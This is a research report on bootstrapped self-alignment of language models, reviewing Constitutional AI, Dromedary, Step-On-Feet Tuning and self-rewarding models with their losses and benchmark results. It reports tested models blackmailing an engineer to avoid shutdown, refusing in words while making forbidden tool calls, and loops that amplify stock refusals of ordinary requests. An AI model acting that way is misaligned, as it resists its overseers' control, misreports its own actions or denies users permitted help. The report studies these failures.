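# Bootstrapping self-alignment: can a model keep improving its own alignment over repeated rounds?

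## How a self-alignment loop works and how its progress is measured

Self-alignment is the training of a language model towards desired behaviour with data or judgements that the model itself produces. A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues, and aligning one means getting it to answer helpfully, honestly and without doing harm. Developers usually pay workers to write good answers or compare pairs of answers, then train the model on the results. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*, counted 77,000 human annotations behind InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, and tried to align a model with fewer than 300 lines of human annotation.

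One motive for self-alignment loops is cost. Another is that human feedback may stop being informative once a model approaches its supervisors' level, which Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) give as a main reason for this research in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*. They use "self" broadly, to include any loop that runs without continuing human labour, even when a separate teacher model or an automatic checker supplies the corrections. In this report, those corrections count as external supervision, meaning any training signal from outside the model being trained. A closed loop receives no new external supervision after it starts.

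A round is one cycle of producing data and training on it. Bootstrapping means running several rounds, each starting with the model the last one improved. Whether the improvement can continue depends on what information enters the loop and whether the signal that training optimises still reflects the behaviour people want.

### One prompt through one round

In an example from *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. In the generating step, the model, which has so far been trained only to be helpful, recommends an app for doing this.

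To revise the answer, the researchers' program adds a prewritten instruction to the conversation, asking the model to point out anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its last answer. The model replies that hacking into someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. A second instruction asks for a rewrite, and the new answer advises against the hacking. The researchers then store the user's question with the rewritten answer, discard the critique and the instructions, and train the model on the pair. After training on many thousands of these pairs, the model gives the cautious answer straight away. In a bootstrapped loop, it would then answer a new batch of prompts, and its better first drafts would be critiqued and rewritten in the next round.

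Instead of revising an answer, the model can write two answers to the same prompt. A judge, which may be the same model with a different prompt, picks the better one, and training moves the model towards that answer and away from the other.

The model could already recognise the problem in this answer when given a general instruction, without a person pointing it out. Training then taught it to avoid such problems without the instruction. For any loop of this kind to work, the model has to do better as a critic, or with guidance, than it does when it answers without help.

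### The training tools

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to train on the stored pairs. Given a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, the developer adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to minimise $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$, which makes the target more probable. The loss doesn't depend on whether the target is good, so the model is trained to reproduce bad targets as well as good ones.

In-context examples are worked questions and answers placed in the prompt ahead of the real question. They change how the model answers and leave its weights alone. Distillation, which means training one model to reproduce the outputs of another, can make the change permanent. In self-alignment the two models are often one model with and without a long prompt:

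$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x,\,c)}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The context $c$ holds the principles and examples. The starting model $p_{\theta_0}$ writes the answers with $c$ in its prompt. The new model is then trained on those answers without $c$, so it has to learn to respond as if $c$ were still in the prompt.

This removed context can have a large effect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant declines an unethical shortcut. Ordinary transcripts lowered the rate of misaligned acts in similar test scenarios from 22 to 15 per cent. Transcripts that the model wrote under extra instructions, which the researchers deleted before training, lowered it to about 3 per cent. In these transcripts, the assistant also reasoned about why it should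 decline.

A model used as a judge receives a prompt, two candidate answers and a criterion. Bai and colleagues presented these as a multiple-choice question and used the probability the judge gave each option as a training target. Rounding these probabilities to 0 or 1 gave much worse results. When the judge reasoned in writing before choosing, it became so confident that they limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. Without this limit, the trained assistant drifted towards extreme responses.

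The judge's verdicts form preference pairs: a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. Developers used to train a separate reward model on such pairs and then apply reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model by trial and score. Direct preference optimisation, introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips the separate model and minimises

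$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the model before this training began, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the new model raises the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the reference, by more than it raises that of the rejected one. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order get the most weight. The formula is the same whether a person or the model itself chose the preferred answer, so self-alignment could use it unchanged.

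The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from the reference. The underlying measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence between two models is zero when both assign the same probability to each answer, and it grows as those probabilities differ more. Suppose an old model refused a request half the time and the new one refuses it nine times in ten. Counting only refusal and compliance, the divergence of the new model from the old is about 0.37. This measures how much the model changed, but not whether the change was an improvement.

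The choice of reference model also matters in a loop. Rafailov and colleagues keep the reference fixed at the starting model. In the multi-round loop of *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) penalise distance from the model at the start of each round. This keeps each round's change small but doesn't limit how much those changes can add up over many rounds.

### Two origins

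Anthropic published Constitutional AI in December 2022. The researchers wrote 16 principles about harmlessness and had a model critique and revise its answer to each prompt four times, using a randomly chosen principle for each critique. They then fine-tuned a plain pretrained model on the revisions and on ordinary helpful answers. In a second stage, the tuned model wrote pairs of answers, and a feedback model, typically another pretrained model, chose the less harmful one. The researchers trained a preference model on these choices and on human labels for helpfulness, then used its scores as the reward for reinforcement learning.

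Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than assistants trained on human labels for harm. But each extra revision made the answers score higher on harmlessness and lower on helpfulness. With too much reinforcement learning, the assistant began to scold users, or to tell those who had sent hostile prompts that they were "valued, and cared for".

Sun and colleagues started further back, with LLaMA-65b, an open base model from Meta that had never been trained on human feedback. They had it write user questions, then answer them using a prompt with 16 principles and five worked examples. The examples showed it how to note which principles applied before replying. They then applied the distillation step described above, which they called principle engraving. The engraved model beat the prompted one on alignment benchmarks, although it had learned only from the prompted one's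 answers. Its replies were too short, so the researchers prompted it to answer at length and retrained the base model on those answers to produce the finished assistant, Dromedary.

So each project went through the process once or twice. Bai and colleagues left repeated training with fresh AI feedback to future work. But if a model that has aligned itself also writes better training answers, another round could make use of that improvement. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (2024) studied this question with runs of up to seven rounds. In industry, the practice has become a loop in which one generation of models helps train the next. Anthropic said in January 2026 that Claude uses its constitution, by then a long explanatory document, to write training conversations and rank possible responses, and that this material can be used to train future versions of Claude. People still write the constitution and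 decide what to do with the results.

### Where outside information enters

A self-aligning model learned most of what it knows about good behaviour from human text in pretraining, along with much of what it has to unlearn. A judge model with the same pretraining will have learned the same mixture. Kutasov and colleagues think Claude 4's misconduct in their tests, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid shutdown, arose because safety training had not covered such situations and the model fell back on how AIs behave in stories. Their evidence is fairly good, since the misconduct became more frequent when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and training on invented stories about well-behaved AIs reduced it.

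A small number of principles and example answers has a large effect on the model, and people also change them midway. When the constitutional assistant grew too harsh, Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory replies. When the engraved model was too terse, Sun and colleagues added a stage. Both corrections came from researchers reading the outputs, which label counts don't include.

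People also choose the prompts, and so decide which behaviour gets corrected. Constitutional AI used 42,496 prompts that people had written to provoke harmful responses. For Dromedary, researchers listed 20 types of question that a model is likely to get wrong. Even *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026), which calls itself data-free, starts from hand-picked topic descriptors. The paper concedes that its method can only amplify knowledge the model already has, and that its checks measure the model's agreement with itself, so an error the model makes consistently still enters training.

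The last entry point for outside information is the test used to decide when to stop. Wang and colleagues ran a loop called R-Zero for 15 rounds on a small model. One part of the system writes mathematics problems, another answers them, and the most frequent answer is treated as correct. Accuracy on a separate test with true answers peaked at round 4 and later declined. None of four signals measured inside the loop, including output variety, predicted the decline. A developer who keeps the model from round 4 has therefore used the test's answers, even if the model was never trained on them.

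The same paper proposes a stopping signal that needs no answer key. The signal is how much worse a small model fitted to one round's text predicts the next round's text. If the fit were exact, it would equal the KL divergence between the two rounds' data plus the change in entropy, or spread, between them. In the R-Zero run, the signal reached zero at round 3. It detects only novelty, so a round full of new and harmful text would score well.

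All this matters because of a theorem, the data processing inequality: processing data cannot add information about something outside it. However cleverly one rearranges a witness's statement, the rearrangement holds no more evidence about the event than the statement did. Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply it to training loops. Let $X$ be the behaviour people want, $Z_t$ the model after round $t$, and $I$ the information that one carries about the other. If each round's data comes only from the current model and chance, then

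$$I(X;Z_{t+1})\le I(X;Z_t)$$

An outside signal $S$, such as a fixed test or rubric, raises the ceiling to $I(X;Z_t)+I(X;S\mid Z_t)$. The added term is the information about $X$ that the signal provides and the model does not already contain.

A closed loop can still improve a model's behaviour. A pretrained model may have plenty of information about good answers and still give bad ones, and a round of training on its own prompted answers can bring that information into use. But the inequality rules out an endless supply of new information. It also suggests a limit to what written principles can add. Once the model has learned their content through training, the added term shrinks, and reading the same 16 sentences again contributes little.

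The training signal also has to stay outside the model being trained. Li and colleagues describe a judge that inferred its own criteria from each conversation and trained repeatedly on its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer of the same answers at every iteration until it rejected nearly all of them. They give no figures, so this evidence is anecdotal, though telling. A constitution's wording stays the same between rounds, but the model interpreting it changes, and the signal changes when the model reads the constitution differently.

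### Three measures of better alignment

Papers in this field call a model "better aligned" based on three different kinds of test. The most common is a win rate for helpfulness, in which a person or a strong model picks the better of two answers to an everyday request. Win rates capture much of what users notice, but a model can easily raise its win rate by changing its style. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that the preferences of model judges did not correlate with concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

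In multiple-choice tests of honesty and harmlessness, the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to a fixed set of answers and counts how often the approved answer ranks highest. Two standard test sets are TruthfulQA, which is built around common misconceptions, and HHH Eval (helpful, honest and harmless). The scores are easy to compute and repeatable, but they measure how well a model recognises good answers rather than how well it produces them.

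Adversarial and agentic tests measure how a model behaves under pressure. Adversarial tests use prompts meant to trick the model into harm, while agentic tests give it tools, such as a database query or a bank transfer, and record what it does with them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched requests with and without tools. In plain chat, the models refused between 44 and 76 per cent of the harmful requests. When tools were available, each model made an unsafe tool call on between 10 and 52 per cent of the requests it had refused in chat. The requests are not perfectly matched, because the tool versions name particular tools and so invite their use. The 10 per cent figure also makes its model, Command R 7B, look safer than it is, because the model called a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests and made an unsafe call every time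 it did.

Larger models also show this split between words and actions. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six frontier models and found that all six sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call in the same interaction. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the models to check authorisation before calling any tool.

An invented example shows how some measures of a loop's progress can improve while another gets worse. A developer runs three rounds on a hospital's chat assistant. In each round, the assistant answers questions under a prompt that asks for thorough, courteous replies, and then trains on those replies. Its win rate against a fixed rival rises from 50 to 64 per cent, and its multiple-choice score for honesty and harmlessness rises from 75 to 78. The developer then connects it to the patient records and sends 100 requests for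 files that the user has no right to see. The original assistant opened 8 of them. The retrained one opens 21, usually adding a polite paragraph about privacy. The loop trained it to be thorough, but the training data contained no tool calls, so it never learned when to refuse to open a file.

A mild version of this happened to Dromedary. The stage that lengthened its answers raised the share that were both truthful and informative from 57 to 61 per cent, but its overall HHH Eval score fell from 85 to 83. Sun and colleagues called the loss a "verbose tax".

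A developer can also make a test less reliable by training the model on similar scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues generated tens of thousands of scenarios resembling their own agentic test, and training on enough of them reduced the rate of misaligned acts on that test to about 1 per cent. The model's results did not improve as much on a broader audit of behaviour that they had kept out of training. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the model advises a user about the user's own ethical dilemma, produced equally good results on the agentic test and better results on the audit.

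## Step-On-Feet Tuning: up to seven rounds of training on prompted answers

In Dromedary's main stage, the untuned base model wrote the training answers, although the tuned model might have written better ones. *Step-On-Feet Tuning* (SOFT), a February 2024 study by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, tested this idea by repeating the process for up to seven rounds. The model it used was small even then, but the study is still useful because it reports scores for each round, including those in which the model got worse.

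### The loop and its loss

The researchers started from LLaMA-2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter base model from Meta, and 7,500 prompts taken at random from the Dromedary team's later question set. For a run of $T$ rounds, they split the prompts into $T$ groups and used each group once. A three-round run trained on about 2,500 new prompts per round, and a seven-round run on about 1,070.

In each round, the current model sees Dromedary's 16 principles, a few worked examples and a new question. In one example a user asks about building an oil lamp. The assistant first notes which principles apply, among them being informative and explaining step by step, and then gives instructions. The model answers the new question in the same manner. The researchers then fine-tune it on the bare question and the answer, as in Dromedary's distillation step. The loss for round $t$ is

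$$L_t(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P_t,\; y\sim p_{\theta_t}(\cdot\mid x,\,I)}\left[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

Here $P_t$ is the round's group of prompts, $I$ contains the principles and examples, and $\theta_t$ is the model at the start of the round, which training updates to $\theta_{t+1}$. The loss differs from Dromedary's distillation loss only in that the current model $\theta_t$ writes the answers instead of the starting model $\theta_0$. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the wider family of methods context-conditioned self-distillation. SOFT belongs to the branch that *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) labels off-policy, because the model trains on text it wrote with the extra context in its prompt.

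The method has no judge and no step that discards bad answers, so any gain has to come from the principles and examples. A second round can improve on the first only if training also improved the answers the model gives *with* the examples.

The researchers checked for such an improvement before running the loop. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on 3,000 of its own prompted answers, gave the examples to both the tuned and the untuned model, and had OpenAI's GPT-4 compare the results. GPT-4 preferred the tuned model on 55 per cent of 101 questions from AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests. On the 80 questions of Vicuna Bench, another such set, the tuned model won 42, lost 30 and tied 8. Both results favoured the tuned model, but random choices would produce a result at least as good on the 101 questions about one time in five, so the premise of the loop was only plausible at this point.

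### From two refusals in five to three in five

In their first attempt, the researchers kept Dromedary's five fixed examples and ran three rounds. By the end, 60.4 per cent of the model's answers were stock refusals. It told a user who wanted to build a wooden enclosure for guinea pigs that, as an AI, it lacked "specific information about guinea pig enclosures". It gave the same reply, with the subject changed, to a user who asked for better titles for a page on medical website design.

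Two of the five examples contained a refusal of this kind. A model trained in a single pass on the same material refused 37.5 per cent of the time, close to the share in its prompt, and further rounds raised the rate well above that. A stock refusal is easy to learn because it fits almost any question. After the first round, the model already tends to refuse without the examples, and the examples strengthen that tendency. Its next batch of training answers therefore contains more refusals, and the model is trained on them just as it is on the other answers.

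The researchers replaced the five examples with a pool of 48 and drew four at random for each batch. People wrote about half of the examples, ChatGPT wrote the rest, and people revised them all. Only five of the 48 were refusals, which gave more explanation than the old refusals. With the new pool, the rate of stock refusals after three rounds fell to 23.4 per cent.

The researchers attribute the improvement to the diversity of the examples. But they had changed several things at once, and the share of refusals among the examples had dropped from 40 per cent to about 10. The model ended up refusing one and a half times as often as its examples did with the old set, and more than twice as often with the pool. So the loop still amplified refusals, and having fewer of them in the prompt may explain much of the improvement. The researchers write that they eased the overfitting without removing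 its root cause.

In a single round of training, the pool of better examples raised the model's score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades two-turn conversations out of ten, from 2.89 to 3.97. Although the model's writing clearly improved, its scores on the two multiple-choice tests barely rose, from 0.403 to 0.408 on TruthfulQA and from 0.701 to 0.705 on HHH Eval.

In their workshop abstract, the researchers call the examples the only fresh data in the loop. Each round also brings new prompts, but these come without answers, and the examples carry the knowledge of people and ChatGPT about what a good answer looks like. Later work supports the researchers' emphasis on examples. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), a model learns facts from a document, with a prompted copy of itself as teacher. The trained model reached 89 per cent accuracy when the teacher saw both the document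 and a worked answer, and 75 per cent when the teacher saw only the document.

### Easy questions first, and the results by number of rounds

The researchers suspected that hard questions did damage early in a run, when the model could not yet answer them well and trained on its poor answers anyway. In a variant called SOFT+, they sorted the prompts from easy to hard before splitting them. Their measure of difficulty was the perplexity of the base model's own answer, $w_1,\dots,w_N$:

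$$\text{Perplexity}=\left(\prod_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{P(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})}\right)^{1/N}$$

The $w_i$ are tokens, the words or word fragments that a model produces one at a time. If the model gave every token a probability of one half, the perplexity would be 2. A low value means the model gave its tokens high probability, which often happens when the question is easy but can also happen when the answer is wrong.

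Every model in this table trained on a total of 7,500 prompts. Each score is the share of multiple-choice questions the model answered correctly, and the last column covers the part of HHH Eval about harm.

| Rounds | Order of prompts | TruthfulQA | HHH overall | HHH harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, five fixed examples | random | 0.403 | 0.701 | 0.621 |
| 1, example pool | random | 0.408 | 0.705 | 0.621 |
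| 3 | random | 0.431 | 0.701 | 0.621 |
| 3 | easy to hard | 0.449 | 0.710 | 0.655 |
| 5 | random | 0.455 | 0.671 | 0.586 |
| 5 | easy to hard | 0.456 | 0.715 | 0.672 |
| 7 | random | 0.448 | 0.679 | 0.586 |
| 7 | easy to hard | 0.474 | 0.710 | 0.672 |

The TruthfulQA results are the best evidence for bootstrapping. Each multi-round run beat the single pass on an equal number of prompts, and five rounds with the prompts in random order raised the score from 0.408 to 0.455, equivalent to about 38 more correct answers on the test's 817 questions. Sorting the prompts helped further at three and seven rounds but made almost no difference at five.

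In the unsorted runs, harmlessness fell from 0.621 to 0.586 by round five while TruthfulQA rose, so a developer tracking only TruthfulQA would have missed the decline. However, the harmlessness scores move in steps of 1/58, so the fall amounts to two questions. The gain from sorting is also small, since the best sorted models answered only three more questions correctly than the single-pass model. By comparison, the score in the unsorted seven-round run dropped by five questions between rounds six and seven alone. The test is too small to show whether the loop made the model less safe or whether sorting made it safer.

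### Why the writing got worse while the test scores held

The sorted runs did well on multiple-choice questions up to the seventh round, but all three scored highest for their written answers on MT-Bench at round two. The seven-round run scored 4.52 at that point, 4.30 after round five, and 3.43 and 3.71 after rounds six and seven. The researchers also had each round's model answer 30 writing and reasoning questions ten times each. The average answer got shorter in the last two rounds, and the models gave less probability to unlikely tokens.

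A multiple-choice test can miss both changes, because the score depends only on which of the supplied answers the model ranks highest. If the model becomes surer of what it already preferred, the ranking and the score stay the same. The model also can't stop too soon, because it isn't writing anything. In a written answer, raising the chance of stopping after each sentence from 10 to 20 per cent halves the average length, from ten sentences to five.

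Results on the written tests were mixed, however. GPT-4 compared the sorted models' answers to the 101 AlpacaEval questions with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. The sorted models' win rate rose from 41.6 per cent after three rounds to 45.5 after five and 50.5 after seven. On MT-Bench, where each conversation includes a follow-up question, scores for the follow-ups were lower throughout. The loop trained on single questions and answers, so the model got no practice at continuing a conversation.

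One of the researchers' two explanations for the late decline is the data processing inequality. They use answer length as a rough measure of how much information is left, but it is a poor one, since padding makes an answer longer without adding information and a correct answer can be short. The theorem also sets only an upper limit. It allows a model to stay at the same level indefinitely, so it can't explain why the writing got worse after round five in one run and round two in another.

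This kind of loop can also fail because training makes the model a worse teacher for the next cycle. In *ReSAIL*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained software agents over three cycles by a similar method, in which the teacher sees a summary of an earlier attempt and the student doesn't. When they tested the models with summaries in view, keeping the tasks and summaries fixed, success fell from cycle to cycle. Training had changed how the model acted without the summary, and this also damaged its use of the summary because both behaviours depend on the same weights.

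Jin and colleagues then penalised changes in how the model behaved with the summary. Without the penalty, a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on one set of household tasks was 54.9, 56.5 and 47.4 per cent over the three cycles. With the penalty alone, it was 52.9, 55.2 and 64.3 per cent. The penalty contains no information about household tasks, so a shortage of information cannot have caused the whole decline. Agent tasks are quite different from SOFT's chat questions, but the result casts doubt on SOFT's assumption that a model's prompted answers keep improving as its unprompted answers improve.

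The researchers' other explanation is that the model's output distribution becomes sharper, with more probability on what was already likely. This fits the thinner tail, and their sampling settings would tend to cause it. They used a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens, and sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. Suppose a model has two ways to continue a sentence, with probabilities of 80 and 20 per cent, and each new model copies the last one's samples perfectly. The rarer continuation falls to 12 per cent after one round and 6 after two, and in the third round the cut-off removes it. The examples in the prompt would complicate this, but to prevent the sharpening they would have to keep restoring what the sampling removes.

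Scores can rise at first even as variety falls. *Self-Consolidating Language Models* (2026) describes a loop in which a model learns to choose which of its own parts to update when it takes in new text. In one version, the number of distinct choices per hundred fell from 64 in round one to 5 in round four, while accuracy rose from 34.3 to 36.5 per cent. In another version, accuracy fell from 35.1 to 6.7 per cent in round three, with 99 distinct choices per hundred. The paper's main results stop at round two, which it treats as an early stopping point.

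SOFT's MT-Bench scores also suggest a simpler cause, the total amount of training. After their first round, the sorted models had seen between about 1,070 and 2,500 prompts and scored between 4.15 and 4.33. The single-pass model with the example pool had seen all 7,500 and scored 3.96. The final models of the three sorted runs, which had also seen all 7,500, scored 3.70, 4.04 and 3.71. So one round on all the prompts did about as badly as several rounds. The sorted runs also left the hardest prompts for last, so their late decline could partly reflect the prompts' difficulty. Sorting can't fully explain the low scores, because five rounds in random order ended at 3.98.

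### A stopping rule based on nonsense questions

To catch the decline early, the researchers wrote ten multiple-choice questions with no sensible answer, such as which of four colours is silent or which planet is made of cheese. They chose questions on which the original LLaMA-2-7B gave the four options almost equal probability, so that later changes would reflect the training and not the model's knowledge.

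The researchers measured the probability that the model would produce the end-of-text token, which marks the end of an answer, at the point where it should name an option. The rule is to stop training when this probability exceeds that of the least likely answer option, because by then the model is more likely to give no answer than to pick one of four options it once rated about equally.

The rule takes almost no compute and needs no answer key or grader. It also suits SOFT, whose later models stopped writing too soon. But it can trigger either because the end-of-text token has become more likely or because the model has started to favour one option over the others. The second change would trigger it even if answers kept their full length. A model that answered dangerous requests fluently and at length would never trigger it, and neither would one that gave long stock refusals.

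The researchers compared benchmark scores for three, five and seven rounds and chose five as the best setting for general use. As with the R-Zero loop, they therefore used outside tests to help choose the final model.

### The comparison with a stronger teacher

For comparison, the researchers used AlpaGasus-2, which starts from the same LLaMA-2-7B. Its developers trained it on about 9,000 examples that ChatGPT, a stronger model, had selected for quality from a set of 52,000, so it had ordinary external supervision. The Vicuna Bench row below shows wins and losses against the single-pass model with five fixed examples.

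| Test | One round, example pool | Five rounds, random order | Five rounds, easy to hard | AlpaGasus-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.408 | 0.455 | 0.456 | 0.368 |
| HHH overall | 0.705 | 0.671 | 0.715 | 0.683 |
| MT-Bench | 3.97 | 3.98 | 4.04 | 4.05 |
| AlpacaEval win rate (%) | 32.0 | 47.5 | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Vicuna Bench | 45–32 | 46–32 | 49–26 | 46–31 |

The five-round models clearly beat AlpaGasus-2 on TruthfulQA, scored higher on AlpacaEval, and were about even with it on MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench. This is a good result for a model that learned from its own answers, but other factors complicate the comparison. ChatGPT, a stronger model, wrote about half of the example pool, so it helped both sides. Dromedary's principles also instruct the model to admit ignorance and be accurate, which is close to what TruthfulQA rewards. The single-pass model had already beaten AlpaGasus-2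 on that test.

Bootstrapping added very little on MT-Bench and Vicuna Bench, where the single pass with better examples had already produced most of the gains. It helped most clearly on TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval. The AlpacaEval result is based on GPT-4's judgments on 101 questions, and Feuer and colleagues found that style easily sways model judges. The tables give one score per model with no margin of error. All the runs start from the same small model, LLaMA-2-7B.

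### Later loops: larger models and other ways to stop

Later researchers have more often changed SOFT's recipe than repeated it. In *I-SHEEP*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treated a single Dromedary-style pass as the first round and ran further rounds on models of up to 72 billion parameters. Each model wrote questions and answers, starting from a small set of seed tasks, and then scored them. The researchers kept only the pairs that scored above a threshold.

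They measured progress with IFEval, which uses a program rather than a model's judgement to check whether answers follow instructions such as a word limit. Models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters improved for two rounds, a 32-billion model for three and a 72-billion model for five. The largest model's strict score rose from 35.7 per cent after the first round to 44.6 after the fifth, then fell to 42.3. SOFT's early peak on MT-Bench may therefore be partly due to the small size of its model.

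SOFT fine-tunes the latest model in every round, so any damage to the weights carries over. I-SHEEP instead trains the original base model each round on data from the latest model. Liang and colleagues compared the two approaches on the 72-billion-parameter model. Restarting from the base model gave an IFEval score of 41.2 per cent at round three, against 38.6 per cent when they kept training the latest model. However, restarting did not prevent the smaller models from losing knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, the 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 51.0 per cent to 40.5 per cent by round three, while the 72-billion-parameter model's score rose.

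The largest model's MT-Bench score also fell, from 7.97 at round three to 5.45 at round four. Liang and colleagues trace the drop to the follow-up questions and blame training data that, like SOFT's, contains only single exchanges.

Larger models do not always keep improving for more rounds. In *UCoder* (2025), where models write programs and the training data depends on the results of running them, the best number of rounds was six at 7 billion parameters, five at 14 billion and four at 32 billion. The smallest model also gained the most. This pattern probably differs from I-SHEEP's because the two methods check the models' work differently. I-SHEEP has each model judge its own work, so a weak model is also a weak judge. Running a program gives the same result whichever model wrote it, and a weak model has more mistakes for the check to remove.

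*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2025) replaces Dromedary's fixed principles with ones the model finds itself. The model drafts an answer, is given a reference answer, and proposes a principle that would bring the draft closer to it. It then rewrites the draft using the principle, without access to the reference. The researchers keep the rewrite whose wording overlaps most with the reference and train the model to produce the draft, principle and rewrite in sequence. The reference answers provide external supervision in every round, and this supervision is much richer than SOFT's 48 examples.

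Even so, the gains flattened at about the same point. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 26.9 per cent to 32.2, 34.4 and 35.6 over three rounds, then fell to 33.4 in the fourth. Granite-3.1-8B, an IBM model, also peaked at round three, while Qwen2.5-7B was still improving slightly at round four. To decide when to stop, Ramji and colleagues had a separate judge model compare each round's answers with those of the round before. The round-four Llama model won 49.4 per cent of these comparisons and the round-four Granite model 47.9 per cent, so their rule selects the round-three version of each. The round-four Qwen model won 60.8 per cent.

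## Self-rewarding models: the model judges its own answers

Step-On-Feet Tuning trained its model on every answer the model wrote, good or bad. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (January 2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University added a selection step. The model judged its own answers, whereas Constitutional AI had typically used a separate feedback model. They argued that a judge trained on human preferences and then frozen limits any model that learns from it. If the model is its own judge, the judge can improve as the model does.

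### One round of self-rewarding

The researchers started from Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta, and fine-tuned it on 3,200 human-written questions and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations. To teach it to judge, they used other Open Assistant questions for which people had ranked several answers. A model tuned on the 3,200 examples wrote a short justification and a score for each answer, and the researchers kept its evaluations only when its scores ranked the answers in the same order as people had. This left 1,630 examples of judging.

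In each round, the model answers each new prompt four times. It then scores every answer three times against a five-point rubric, with one point each for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise, and averages the scores. Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool carpet, and the four answers average 4.3, 3.7, 3.7 and 2.0. The answers that scored 4.3 and 2.0 become a preference pair, and the other two go unused. If all four averages are equal, the researchers drop the prompt. They then train the model on the pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), and the trained model writes and scores the answers in the next round.

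The wording of the rubric strongly affects how well the model's judgments match people's. Before the model was trained to judge, it ranked 65.1 per cent of answer pairs in the same order as people did when the rubric added up points, but only 26.6 per cent with an older prompt that described five grades of quality.

Yuan and colleagues report three iterations, but the first is the supervised training on human examples. The self-rewarding loop ran for two rounds, with 3,964 preference pairs in the first and 6,942 in the second. The model's own scores determined the preferred answer in each pair, but the prompts in the main runs came from Llama 2-Chat, a fixed model that Meta had already aligned with a large body of human annotations. Claude 2, another outside model, compared saved versions of the model during each round to help decide when to stop.

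### Win rates and judging accuracy

The win rates below come from AlpacaEval 2, which gives a model 805 everyday requests and uses GPT-4 to compare its answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. Judging accuracy is the share of answer pairs that the model ranks the same way people did.

| Model | Win rate (%) | Judging accuracy (%) | Average answer length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers only | – | 65.1 | – |
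| Judging examples added | 9.94 | 78.7 | 1,092 |
| After one self-rewarding round | 15.38 | 80.4 | 1,552 |
| After two self-rewarding rounds | 20.44 | 81.7 | 2,552 |

The win rate doubled in two rounds. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model wrote each one. They ranked later models higher, as GPT-4 had.

The evidence that the judge improves itself is weaker. Its accuracy rose by 16.6 points in all, but 13.6 of those came from the examples selected using human rankings. The two self-rewarding rounds added the other three points on a held-out set of 541 examples, so some of that gain could be chance. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the judge improved because judging is an instruction-following task, and the model was getting better at following instructions.

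The gains were also uneven. Scores on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, fell from 57.5 to 53.1 per cent over the two rounds, and win rates barely changed for mathematics and logical reasoning. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) responds to the weakness in mathematics by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. Yuan and colleagues suggested that a better judge might catch subtler safety problems in later rounds, but they ran no safety evaluation.

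### Longer answers and the first fixes

Answers more than doubled in length over the two rounds, which makes the win rates harder to interpret. Model judges tend to favour long answers, and here the model itself chose the training pairs and GPT-4 graded the result. The effect of a mild preference for length grows with each round, because longer answers win more pairs, the model learns to write longer answers, and the next round's pairs start from those.

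*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured such preferences by changing one feature of an answer at a time. Judges and reward models preferred the more verbose version 60.1 per cent of the time and the more structured version 89.5 per cent of the time. Across the features studied, the presence of a feature had a correlation of +0.36 with the trained models' preferences and −0.12 with people's. The paper's remedy is to add training pairs in which the answer with the favoured feature loses, which requires someone to know which feature to correct.

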